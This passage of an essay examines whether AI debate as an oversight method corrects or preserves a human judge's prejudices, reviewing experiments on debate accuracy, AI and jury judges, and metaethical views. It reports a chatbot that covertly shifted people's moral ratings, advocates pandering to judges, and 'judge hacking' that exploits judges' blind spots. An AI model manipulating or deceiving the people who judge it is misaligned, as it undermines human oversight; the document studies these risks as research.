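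Vargiu and Nai note that outside the laboratory, many contrasting messages compete for people's attention. None of these experiments gave the same person two opposing chatbots.

### Advocates with leanings of their own

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) set AI advocates against each other on moral and opinion questions to test whether a model argues better for a position it already favours. The judge was also an AI model. To find out what each of four models favoured, they asked it 300 questions five times each, then asked reworded versions. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. "Belief" in this experiment therefore means a stable answer, whatever is happening inside the model.

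The models then debated each other in three turns of about 200 words each. They were more persuasive when they defended the positions they had given as their own. Yet when another AI model compared the arguments that the same debater had written for each side, it tended to rate the arguments against the debater's own position higher, particularly for clarity and relevance.

If this holds for human judges, the advocates' values could tip a debate that the judge's values were meant to decide. Irving and colleagues proposed correcting unequal skill by training one network to play both sides, but that would not solve this problem. A network that leans towards banning cages would argue one side in line with its leaning and the other against it. Organizers could instead pair two equally skilled models that lean in opposite directions, if they could find them. The four models in the experiment shared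 at least some leanings. For example, they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise when the two conflicted.

That shared leaning also makes the result harder to interpret. If all four models favour the same side of a question, that side may be easier to defend, or the AI judge may have favoured it before the debate began. Either could make the models look more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. The researchers had each model argue both sides in some debates, which evens out differences in skill between models but not differences between positions. So the experiment gives a reason to check advocates for leanings, but it doesn't show how much those leanings would affect a human judge.

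When the debaters took turns, the second one also had an advantage, presumably because it could answer the other's latest argument and its own final argument went unanswered. Organizers can address this by having both debaters submit each round at the same time.

### When the verdict stays the same but the values change

If the advocates are equal in skill and in everything else, the judge's verdict might be the one her original values would have produced, but that wouldn't mean she still has those values.

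*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* offers some evidence that an AI system can shift moral judgments. Its chatbot secretly tried to change people's ratings of immoral acts. The clearest comparison comes from the 26 of 53 participants who had given both high and low ratings. Their average rating for the acts they had rated low rose from 3.19 to 4.44 on the nine-point scale, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Their average for the acts they had rated high fell from 7.49 to 7.10, then to 6.97. Ratings hardly changed for acts discussed with a neutral chatbot, and people found the two chatbots equally convincing.

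The sample is small, and the design has a weakness. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The acts in the neutral conversations would not have revealed the drift on their own, because their average rating started near the middle, at 5.4.

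It is also unclear whether people's values changed. Their views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently, and someone who rates a manager's favouritism as worse after a conversation may just have realized that it harms more people than she thought. Still, advocates might be able to change how much weight a judge gives to different values. If two advocates do so in opposite directions, the effects on her verdict may cancel out even though her values have changed.

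After the debate about cages, for example, Nora's scores were −2 for food prices, −3 for jobs and +8 for animal suffering. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, they gave a total of −1.4. Now suppose the advocate for the ban had raised her weight for animal suffering to 0.12, while the opponent's stories about unemployed farm workers had raised her weight for jobs to 0.6, leaving 0.28 for food prices. Her total would still be −1.4. Anyone looking at the verdict, or even at the total behind it, would think the advocates had not changed her values.

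The effect would appear in her later decisions. Suppose the city asks her next month about a tax on imported eggs, which she scores at −5 for food prices, +5 for jobs and 0 for animal suffering. She would have opposed it under her old weights, which give a total of −0.5, but she would support it under her new ones, which give +1.6. To find out whether a debate had changed the judge's values, an organizer would have to ask her about other issues before and after it, because the verdict alone wouldn't reveal a change.

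### Whether the better reasons get through

Someone who objects to judges falling back on their own values can still hope that better reasons will change the judge's mind when the two sides' manipulation cancels out. But this can happen only if the judge responds to reasons, and the last experiment by Landes and colleagues casts some doubt on whether judges do.

They gave 663 people in Britain everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell an old laptop to your uncle for the agreed $200 after finding that you could get $300 for it online. An AI system recommended the selfish choice. With its recommendation, some people received good reasons, others received a neutral restatement of the situation, and a third group received absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

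On a 100-point scale, the bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice. Good reasons did not move them further by a statistically significant amount. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. The researchers conclude that people deferred to the recommendation unless something about it seemed obviously wrong.

In a debate, the judge hears two opposite recommendations and can't defer to both. If the AI advocate's influence in this experiment came mostly from deference, much of it might disappear once another AI system disagreed. The judge would then have only the reasons and her prior to go on, and if good reasons have little effect on her, her prior would decide. That is the kind of fallback verdict both views assume. The critic would also have lost her best hope of improving the judge. An advocate could still do some good by showing that the other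 side's reasons were absurd, though it would have the same incentive to make sound reasons look absurd.

The experiment doesn't show that people ignore reasons. Its dilemmas were minor, the participants read only a short piece of advice, and it could have missed a small effect. The good reasons may also have told people little that they hadn't already considered, such as that $300 is more than $200. In the election study, by contrast, Waldron reports that the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

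People may respond more to information they lacked than to moral considerations they have already weighed, which would reconcile these results. If so, a debate would correct Nora's beliefs about farm jobs more easily than it would change the weight she gives to hens. This is a guess from experiments with different questions and methods. An organizer could test it by giving one group of judges new facts and another group new arguments about how much familiar facts should count.

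### A market with biased customers

Equal competition might also leave the judge's values in charge in a less attractive way, by encouraging both advocates to tell her she is right if that is what she wants to hear. They compete for her verdict much as businesses compete for customers, and businesses do well by giving customers what they want.

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models a newspaper market in which readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and newspapers can slant stories accordingly. If readers share the same beliefs, competition lowers prices but doesn't improve accuracy, because all the newspapers slant their stories the same way. Newspapers slant in different directions when readers disagree, so someone who read them all could piece together an accurate picture. In this model, differences in readers' beliefs improve accuracy more than competition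 does.

A debate with a single judge resembles the market in which every reader thinks alike. Carro and colleagues told a model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own position, then let the model choose which side to defend. It tended to choose the judge's side. Two advocates who were free to choose might both tell the judge what she already thinks. Assigning sides prevents this by making one of them argue against her, but both can still choose reasons that appeal to what she already cares about, such as the one about British sailors in the Bristol merchant's debate.

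Someone who thinks the judge's values ought to decide may see nothing wrong with advocates appealing to them. This is harder to accept if the judge has a bias that she would reject on reflection, because the advocates will appeal to that too, and neither has any reason to tell her about it if doing so would make them lose.

Debate has one advantage over a newspaper market, since the judge has to hear both sides. But that doesn't help with a consideration that neither advocate expects her to care about. A panel of judges with different values might help, because an argument that wouldn't persuade the merchant could persuade another judge, which would give an advocate a reason to make it.

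## Whether debate corrects judges who start out wrong

The charge that debate preserves prejudice would be much weaker if debates regularly corrected judges who started out wrong. The best evidence comes from experiments on factual questions, in which some mistaken judges do change their minds. It isn't obvious what such a correction would look like on a moral question.

### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, rather than by whether the conclusion follows from the premises. One example is the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. It sounds fine because roses are flowers, but the same reasoning would prove that cows, which also need water, are flowers.

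Irving and colleagues list belief bias first among their reasons to worry about debate. If one advocate opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the other may have no argument that can change her mind. A debate follows a single line of argument, which may depend on a premise that both advocates accept but the judge doesn't. The advocates would probably also learn to influence the bias itself, which would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and do harm otherwise.

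They suggested taking a majority vote, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. The instructions might matter too, since people can score higher on science tests when the questions are worded to be about what is known rather than what they believe. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* offers a little support for training. Its human judges often sided with a debater who used a biasing tactic, but the few who based their verdicts on inconsistencies sided with that debater less often. They may have been better judges to begin with.

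### Believers and sceptics about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. Each person gave a first answer, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o advocates on opposite sides or a single GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time. There were 448 sessions with two advocates and 448 with a consultant.

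| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about 7 points in accuracy from debate. Overall, judges' final accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy, and among mainstream judges it was 15.2 points higher. Both differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce gaps that large. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which wasn't significant. The paper's abstract presents 15.2 and 4.7 as improvements in accuracy, so they are easy to mistake for gains from before the debate to after it.

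The sceptics began almost as accurate as everyone else, so their general outlook is a poor guide to who started out wrong. Someone can trust masks and still misjudge a claim about how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. Results for judges whose first answer was wrong are more useful, and they are less favourable to debate. Among mainstream judges, the published figures imply that people switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions under both debate and consultancy. Debate did better because fewer people switched from right to wrong, 8.6% compared with 22.9% under consultancy. Among sceptics, debate produced slightly fewer corrections than consultancy, at about 18% of sessions compared with 20%.

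Debate mostly protected people from losing correct beliefs. When a consultant argued for the truth against a mistaken judge, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time, which is more than debate achieved at any level of confidence. But when a consultant argued for a falsehood against a judge who was right, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. A judge who could tell which consultants were truthful wouldn't need a debate, so the truthful consultants' success doesn't give critics of fallback verdicts a usable alternative.

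Under debate, the mistaken judges who were least confident corrected 61.5% of their errors, while the most confident corrected 33.3%. A judge as sure as the Bristol merchant would therefore probably be hard to correct.

The experiment provides little evidence about manipulation. When Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the advocates' tactics, the most common was presenting conflicting evidence, and appeals to empathy or personal stories were rare. Such advocates are very different from the superhuman persuaders whose tricks are supposed to cancel each other out.

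### Supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules

In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. The 507 participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that someone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one has. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research and gave up. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in three rounds of up to 100 words a side, and others questioned a single consultant.

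The main result comes from 92 of these people, who judged a debate alone and then answered the same specific question again. Their accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who heard a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The 45 people in the debate group who began with the false general belief are the most relevant to the question of frozen prejudice. Nine of them (20.0%) had the specific question right before the debate, and 20 (44.4%) had it right afterwards. That is a large change, but it wasn't significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. The group's final accuracy was also still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. And because the debate group as a whole started below 50%, some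 of the rise could have come from people who were guessing and guessed better the second time.

Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing. This group's final accuracy was almost the same as the others', which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit carries over. It may, but the result is also compatible with no benefit. Carryover matters because a judge who changes her answer but not the outlook behind it will make the same kind of mistake next time.

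The gain here was more than twice as large as the one in the COVID-19 experiment. Differences in method could explain that, but so could the topics, since few people have strong feelings about mirror molecules. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information a judge lacks, and less when it has to revise something she already believes. If they are right, debate should help less against a prejudice, which is usually something the judge already believes.

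### When the judge is a model

Developers who train with debate often use an AI model as the judge because human judges are slow and expensive. The results with AI judges were mixed. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

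Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold either the true general belief or the false one. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. The same debates widened the gap between the two versions, much as Irving and Askell feared would happen with weak judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the false belief, improving from 3.5% to 20.2%. However, the instructions told each model to answer from its assigned perspective and also to abandon that perspective if given strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its answers may have been following the first instruction.

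Debate can help weak judges when the advocates know more than the judges do. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a weakened judge that also read a rebuttal from the first speaker was nearly as accurate as the normal judge without one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that model judges more often erred by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. Carro and colleagues summarize its main lesson: debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition makes sense for mathematics, but in the debate on cage farming, nobody knows how to check whether the advocates are better than Nora at judging how much a hen's suffering should count.

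### Whether a jury corrects its members or averages them

An advocate that discovers a judge's blind spot can exploit it in every debate. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this judge hacking in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues on theoretical grounds that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

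How much it helps to add judges depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a trick fools any one judge 30% of the time. If three judges err independently, it fools a majority about 22% of the time. If they all have the same blind spot, it still works 30% of the time. *when consensus acquits* notes that the standard theory of collective verdicts, going back to Condorcet, assumes that judges receive independent evidence. People who grew up with the same prejudice don't satisfy that assumption, and neither do similar AI models. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, the best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%, because the best judges mostly made the same mistakes.

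Human juries did better. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Groups in which most members had started with the true general belief were right 86.1% of the time after the debate, compared with 44.4% for groups in which most had started with the false one. The debate had improved both, but voting couldn't correct an error that most members shared. Discussing a debate in small groups before answering again didn't help either, as people's accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

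In discussions among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were correct than when they were mistaken. The rates were 25.8% and 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% and 8.6% in panels of seven, even though the correct judges had reported more confidence. This may mean that the wrong answers were more persuasive, or that the models held more firmly to the false beliefs they had been told to hold. The pattern reversed when the researchers built panels from different models and gave them different invented backgrounds. In diverse panels of seven, outnumbered correct judges gave way 11.1% of the time and outnumbered mistaken ones 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Members of the human groups switched about equally often in each direction.

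Diversity therefore seems to be what lets a jury correct its members, at least when there is a right answer and their separate errors scatter around it. With value weights, a jury may only find the middle. If Ruth and Nora averaged their weights, the ban would score −0.35 on the corrected facts, and the city would keep its cages. This compromise would be a correction only if the best weights happened to lie near the middle, and neither woman has evidence that they do.

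Twelve Bristol merchants on a jury would share much the same prejudice, so averaging their judgments would not remove it. Adding survivors of the slave ships would bring in people who knew things the merchants didn't and weighed the considerations very differently, but the merchants could still outvote them. The verdict would then depend on who chose the jurors and how many came from each group. Carro and colleagues open their paper with a trial lawyers' maxim, "The case is won or lost in jury selection," which applies especially strongly here.

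### Questions without an agreed answer

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) asked five language models questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether doctors should paralyse one patient to save others from paralysis. The models could take a side or call the question debatable, and they were often neutral when they answered directly. They took sides much more often when they compared two cases as judges, and usually also after a debate, although they could have declared a tie.

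The researchers then varied which models argued and which one judged. The share of ties depended mostly on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters, so they conclude that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because a judge could declare a tie on 30% of the questions with every pair of debaters and still change sides on many of the others. In the earlier experiment, an AI judge usually chose the same side of a moral question whichever models were arguing, which is more direct evidence, though also ambiguous.

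If a model calls a question debatable but picks a winner when asked to judge, its verdict may result more from being asked to judge than from any settled view. Something similar could happen to a person who had never thought about cage farming until the city asked her to decide, but the experiment had no human judges.

### Changing the judge's standard

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, changed the judge's values to test the effect on its verdicts. The debate was about whether free will exists, a question they call defeasible because better reasons could in principle defeat any position on it. One AI debater argued as an empiricist, who trusts observation and experiment, and the other as a supernaturalist, who believes in a non-physical soul. Over five rounds, each challenged the other's claims and answered challenges to its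 own.

Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates under each of three standards, always from the same opening positions. After each exchange, an AI judge scored both sides from 0 to 1 for logic and again for ethics. The ethical standard was deontological, meaning it concerned duties rather than consequences. The judge combined the scores using weights the researchers chose, then named a winner if the gap was big enough and otherwise left the exchange unresolved.

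| Judge's standard | Debates won by the empiricist | Debates won by the supernaturalist | Exchanges left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 7.8% |
| Half logic, half ethics | 10 | 0 | 11.8% |
| Ethics only | 2 | 9 | 73.2% |

The last row adds up to 11, presumably because one debate was a tie. The supernaturalist's claims about the soul kept losing for lack of evidence when the standard was logic. The supernaturalist made broadly the same case when the standard was ethics, but its argument that people can't be morally responsible without free will scored well, and it won most of those debates.

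Giovannelli and Kent say the exchanges went unresolved because both debaters preferred to argue about logic and evidence, so a judge who cared only about ethics usually had nothing to choose between. Each debate had about 50 exchanges, so roughly 13 of them determined the winner under the ethical standard. The debaters' preference probably also explains why giving ethics half the weight didn't help the supernaturalist, since even a heavily weighted value can make no difference if nobody argues about it.

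This small experiment tested a single question and used one model, o4-mini, in every role. The debaters also revised their positions after each round in response to the verdicts, so their arguments diverged as the debates went on. Still, it is a clear case of debaters arguing under a standard without examining it. The judge's weights stayed fixed because the design gave the debaters no way to challenge them. Nora, by contrast, could change her weights if an advocate persuaded her to.

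### From correcting facts to correcting values

The factual experiments might suggest that debate could correct a judge's values too. Belief bias affects moral arguments as well as factual ones, and a person who can admit she was wrong about supersonic aircraft may also be able to admit that she has been unfair to hens. Many moral mistakes are also partly factual, and a debate could correct the merchant's false beliefs about Africans just as it corrected some people's beliefs about technology.

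But debate works on facts partly because one side has the truth to draw on. In the debate about the 1970s, one advocate could cite Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other had to argue as if reliable supersonic aircraft didn't exist. Once Ruth and Nora have agreed on how caged hens live, no comparable fact settles how much it matters, and neither advocate needs to say anything false to argue about it. Whatever advantage honesty has in a factual debate may therefore disappear when the decision depends on how much weight the judge gives to each consideration.

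There is also no way to score the result. Carro and colleagues left out subjective questions because a shift in someone's beliefs about them wouldn't show improved judgment. If a debate moved the weight Nora gives animal suffering from 0.1 to 0.24, an experimenter could record the change but couldn't mark it right or wrong.

An experimenter could at least test whether priors were deciding the verdicts. In the supersonic and mirror-molecule debates, people with the false general belief began 42 percentage points less accurate than people with the true one and finished 26 points less accurate, so their starting points mattered less after the debate. The experimenter could make the same comparison on cage farming, without knowing the right answer, by giving supporters and opponents of a ban the same debate and checking whether their views move closer together. If the gap stays as wide as before,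 the critic is right that the debate has left everyone where they were. If it narrows, something other than their priors has moved them. That could be better reasons or a more skilful advocate, so the experimenter would need to repeat the debate with different advocates on each side to tell which.

The judge's later views might serve as a check when there is no answer key. Nora could agree in advance on what a fair examination of her values would involve, such as visiting farms, talking to families who struggle to afford food, and reading the best arguments on both sides. If she still agreed with the debate's verdict after a year of this, that would be some evidence that the debate had corrected her.

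However, the debate itself might have caused the later view. The chatbot that secretly shifted people's moral ratings still had an effect two weeks afterwards, and a belief isn't better founded just because it has lasted a year. Comparing two groups with similar starting views would avoid this problem. One group would judge a debate, while the other would skip it and spend the year on the examination. If the first group's verdicts on the day of the debate resembled the second group's verdicts at the end of the year, the debate would have led people to roughly the views they reach through their own reflection. It couldn't have influenced that reflection, because the second group skipped the debate.

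Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, and it would be slow, since every moral question would need its own group and its own year. It would also have the same faults as whatever examination the participants accepted. If the merchant and his friends spent the year talking only to other merchants, a debate would probably pass the test if it left their views unchanged and fail if it turned them against the slave trade.

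## Whether a judge's values can be mistaken, and which error is worse

An experimenter who checks a moral verdict against the judge's own later reflection assumes that reflection sets the standard, but philosophers disagree about this. Some think the correctness of a moral judgment depends on facts that nobody's attitudes can change. Others think it depends on what people would endorse under ideal conditions, or only on the attitudes people have now. The sense in which Nora's weight of 0.1 for animal suffering could be wrong depends on which view is right, and on the last view it may not be able to be wrong.

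### Facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses a diamond to explain objective facts. The diamond would still be made of carbon if everyone believed otherwise. But if it were worth $1,000 and everyone came to think it was worth more, its value would rise. Moral realists think that moral facts, like the diamond's composition, don't depend on what people believe.

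If they are right, Nora can be wrong about how much a hen's suffering matters, as she was wrong about farm jobs. She could be wrong even after a year of reflection, and so could everyone else in the city. The Bristol merchant's verdict could be wrong even if he would defend it under every condition he accepts as fair. This helps the critic of fallback verdicts, who no longer has to show that the merchant would ever change his mind.

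But realism doesn't tell anyone how to find the moral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objective facts are the ones we can all be mistaken about, so if morality is objective, we have no guarantee that we can know it. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turns the evolutionary debunking argument against realism itself. She asks realists how evolution's influence on what people value relates to the independent moral truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were close to the truth. If realists answer that evolution favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks a better explanation is that evolution favoured values that helped people leave descendants. Caring for one's children, for example, would have done so whether or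 not it was objectively good.

A realist who can't answer her has as much reason to distrust the values Nora would reach by reflection as Nora's current values.

### What the judge would value under ideal conditions

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. On this account, the weight Nora uses is wrong if she would use a different one under those conditions. That is close to the definition of prejudice used here, except that the judge herself decides which conditions count as fair.

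Lewis points out that the definition leaves open who "we" are. If "we" means Nora alone, her verdict against the ban and Ruth's verdict for it could both be correct, each for the woman who gave it. If "we" means everyone, and people would still disagree under ideal conditions, there may be no correct weight. This is a bigger problem for a city than for two shoppers, because a city needs a single law about cages.

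This account favours the critic if ideal conditions would change the judge's verdict, and the defender if they wouldn't. It is hard to say which conditions are ideal, and some philosophers also ask why anyone who thinks attitudes create value should idealize those attitudes. A flat battery can make a watch wrong only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if Nora's attitudes determine what is valuable for her, it isn't obvious why she should improve them before relying on them. She could answer that she wants her values to be well informed, but then her reason for reflecting is one of her present attitudes.

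### What the judge values now

On the simplest version of the view that present attitudes decide, "cage farming is acceptable" just means that the speaker approves of it. So Nora can't be mistaken about how much hens matter if 0.1 really is the weight she gives them. This favours the defender, though Nora's verdict could still rest on false beliefs or leave out something she cares about.

Conitzer imagines humans who are aligned with ants, in that they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. The humans fail to stop a disease from spreading, though they could have found ways to stop it by spending some time learning about the world. Such a failure can happen even if the ants' values aren't mistaken. Similarly, a system that serves Nora's present attitudes has to do more than repeat her present opinions.

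Expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, without reporting it. Attitudes don't normally count as mistaken. *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley, 2018) notes that someone who wants the cat to be on the mat when it isn't has an unsatisfied desire but needn't have made an error. Yet people do doubt their moral judgments. Simon Blackburn explains this doubt as a worry that a judgment wouldn't survive improvements the person admires, such as more information, imagination or sensitivity. So Nora can wonder whether 0.1 is a mistake even if there is no moral fact for her to get wrong.

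Bex-Priestley pictures these improvements as a great hall of imaginary observers, some better informed and some more sensitive. Nora admires one observer, who admires another, and the series may end with an observer who wouldn't change anything about herself. Doubting the 0.1 means thinking that the observers along this path might reject it. The series could also go on forever or return to an earlier observer, and a different path could end with someone who disagrees.

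Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that this explanation fails for a person's most secure values. He calls a value stable if it would survive every change its holder sees as an improvement. Suppose the Roman emperor Caligula had perfectly coherent views and a stable belief that he should torture people. We can say he is wrong. On Blackburn's explanation, though, he can't suspect this himself, because he would have to think some improvement might change his mind, and none would. By the same reasoning, we couldn't doubt our own stable values, and Egan thinks it smug to claim immunity from an error that other people can make.

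Blackburn replied that a value is safe only if no real improvement would overturn it, including improvements its holder couldn't recognize as such. Critics answer that this still doesn't explain what a person is thinking when she thinks one of her own stable values might be wrong. Bex-Priestley accepts that expressivists can't coherently have that thought, but he sees this as an argument against unhealthy moral scepticism rather than a defect.

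If expressivism is true, the critic can sincerely call the merchant's verdict wrong. But if the low weight the merchant gives Africans is stable, nothing he would recognize as an improvement will make him agree with the critic. Nora's case is easier. If visiting a farm would change her mind, and she would count the visit as an improvement, then the weight she assigns may be mistaken by her own standards.

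### If there are no independent moral facts

If there are no independent moral facts, the dispute about fallback verdicts might seem to disappear. Bentham's Bulldog makes the related claim that if AI systems reflect on morality and discover that nothing is objectively valuable, objective value can't conflict with what people want, and the systems will just produce an upgraded version of human values. They could decide like a parliament in which each moral theory is represented in proportion to how many people would accept it after ideal reflection.

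That removes one conflict, but the "upgraded" values may still differ from people's present ones. Nora would keep the cages under her present values but might ban them under her upgraded ones. Somebody would still have to decide which values to follow, and the absence of moral facts doesn't settle that.

Bentham's Bulldog also addresses the fear that reflection would make people's values more consistent at the expense of things they care about. He says that people who value coherence should welcome the change, and that if rationality doesn't require coherence, AI systems that are good at philosophy shouldn't give it much weight. But people can value coherence to different degrees. Nora might want her views about dogs and hens to fit together, though not enough to give up cheap eggs, and a system that gave consistency slightly more weight than she does would reach a different verdict.

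The dispute would remain even if error theory were true. Error theory is the view that moral judgments aim at truth but always fail because the world contains no moral properties. On this view, neither Ruth's verdict nor Nora's is true, but the city still has to do something about the cages. Its residents can still ask whether they would rather act on their current attitudes or on the ones they would have after examining them. Without independent moral facts, the critic has to give up only the claim that people could be wrong even if nothing would ever lead them to see it.

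Neither side can win by placing the burden of proof on the other, a move the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "slippery and indecisive". Philosophers often assume that common sense favours realism, but many studies meant to test this seem instead to have tested whether people think the same moral rules apply to everyone. People's reluctance to defer to experts on moral questions may even count against realism.

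### The cost of each error

Whoever organizes a debate therefore has to act without knowing which account is true or which of the judge's values are prejudices. They can err by leaving a prejudice in place or by talking the judge out of a sound value.

An illustrative calculation shows how to compare them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one of Nora's values is a prejudice, and either error would cost 100. The organizers could leave the value alone or put her through a process meant to correct it. The process misses 40% of prejudices and corrupts 20% of sound values. The expected costs are:

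*keeping the value: 0.3 × 100 = 30*

*trying to revise it: (0.3 × 0.4 × 100) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 100) = 12 + 14 = 26*

Revising is slightly better here, but it stops being better if any one of these is true: the process corrupts more than about 26% of sound values, the chance of a prejudice is below 25%, or losing a sound value is at least 29% worse than keeping a prejudice. Small changes in any of these figures can reverse the answer, and nobody knows the true figures.

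The 30% can include doubt about the three accounts. For example, it could combine a 50% chance that a settled value can be mistaken at all with a 60% chance that, if so, this one is. History might justify a higher figure. Evan Williams, quoted by Bentham's Bulldog, doubts that any past society avoided grave moral wrongs such as systematic discrimination.

The closest evidence for the other two rates comes from factual questions. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people who judged alone kept about 65% of their wrong answers after the debate and abandoned about 11% of their right ones. If people revised their values at the same rates, revising would lead to a loss of about 27, which is still less than 30. But people may give up values more or less easily than factual beliefs, and the debaters in the experiment were not superhuman persuaders.

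The comparison also changes if people can correct an error later. Suppose correction reduces the loss from 100 to 40 by stopping the harm.

| | Cost of keeping | Cost of revising |
|---|---|---|
| No later correction | 30 | 26 |
| Later correction of prejudices only | 12 | 18.8 |
| Later correction of both errors | 12 | 10.4 |

If people can later correct a prejudice but can't recover a lost value, keeping the judge's current values is clearly better. If they can do both, revising them is better again. So the possibility of correction favours keeping them only if a prejudice is easier to correct than a lost value is to recover.

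A mistake may be easier for Nora to correct. If she keeps her value but still doubts it, the doubt gives her a reason to return to the question. Someone who has lost a sound value may see the loss as progress and never want the value back. The merchant has no such doubt, so if he keeps his prejudice, someone else will have to correct it.

### Doing nothing while people deliberate

Falling back to inaction or further deliberation, as Irving and Askell propose in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, is a middle course between keeping a judge's values and revising them. They count a system as aligned if it recognizes what it doesn't know and acts accordingly, and they suggest delaying a potentially catastrophic decision to gather more data. They acknowledge that inaction may not be the best choice but call it "hopefully safe".

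Delay protects people from the influence of AI systems, but it also favors the status quo, since the hens stay in their cages. If the merchant had returned the question of the slave trade for further deliberation in 1800, the ships would have kept sailing. Parliament didn't abolish the trade until 1807, and in the meantime British ships carried tens of thousands of Africans across the Atlantic each year.

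Delay can still be worthwhile if people use the time to find a better way to examine values. Suppose a year's delay does 10 units of harm if Nora's value is a prejudice, or 3 on average. If researchers halve the rate of corruption in that year, the average harm from revising her value will fall from 26 to 19, or to 22 including the delay. If they make no progress, the total will be 29.

More deliberation by the same people may not be enough. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human judge as a black box that a procedure can question repeatedly. Asking often enough can overcome random errors, so it doesn't matter much if Nora is tired one afternoon. But if she undervalues hens every time, asking her again won't help. In an online comment, Irving explains that systematic bias might make the result unsafe even if people could examine every branch of the argument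 instead of the one line the advocates chose. He thinks researchers may find debate rules that withstand some kinds of systematic error. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, lists open research problems inspired by Irving and Askell's paper, and a delay might give researchers time to solve some of them.

While it waits, the city could also forbid new cages but let farmers keep the old ones, so that the hens and the people who buy eggs would share the burden of the delay.

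### Verdicts that lapse

Another compromise is to act on the judge's verdict but make it expire. The philosopher Will MacAskill suggests something similar for society, in an interview that Wiblin summarizes. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards something good, because nobody yet knows what an ideal future looks like. He compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which he sees as having locked in a process of deliberation that allows experiments, while leaving particular outcomes open.

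The Convention's treatment of the slave trade shows both the benefit and the harm of this approach. The Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808, and it barred amendments to that clause until then. Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed. The expiry date let Congress end the trade, but the delegates had protected it for twenty years.

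An expiry date helps only if something is likely to change before then. In the illustrative case, suppose later correction would reduce the loss from a prejudice to 40, while a corrupted value would stay corrupted. Keeping Nora's value is then better than revising it if the chance of later correction is above about 37%. If the city reopens the question with the same judge and arguments, that chance may be much lower. A new judge or new evidence about hens would raise it.

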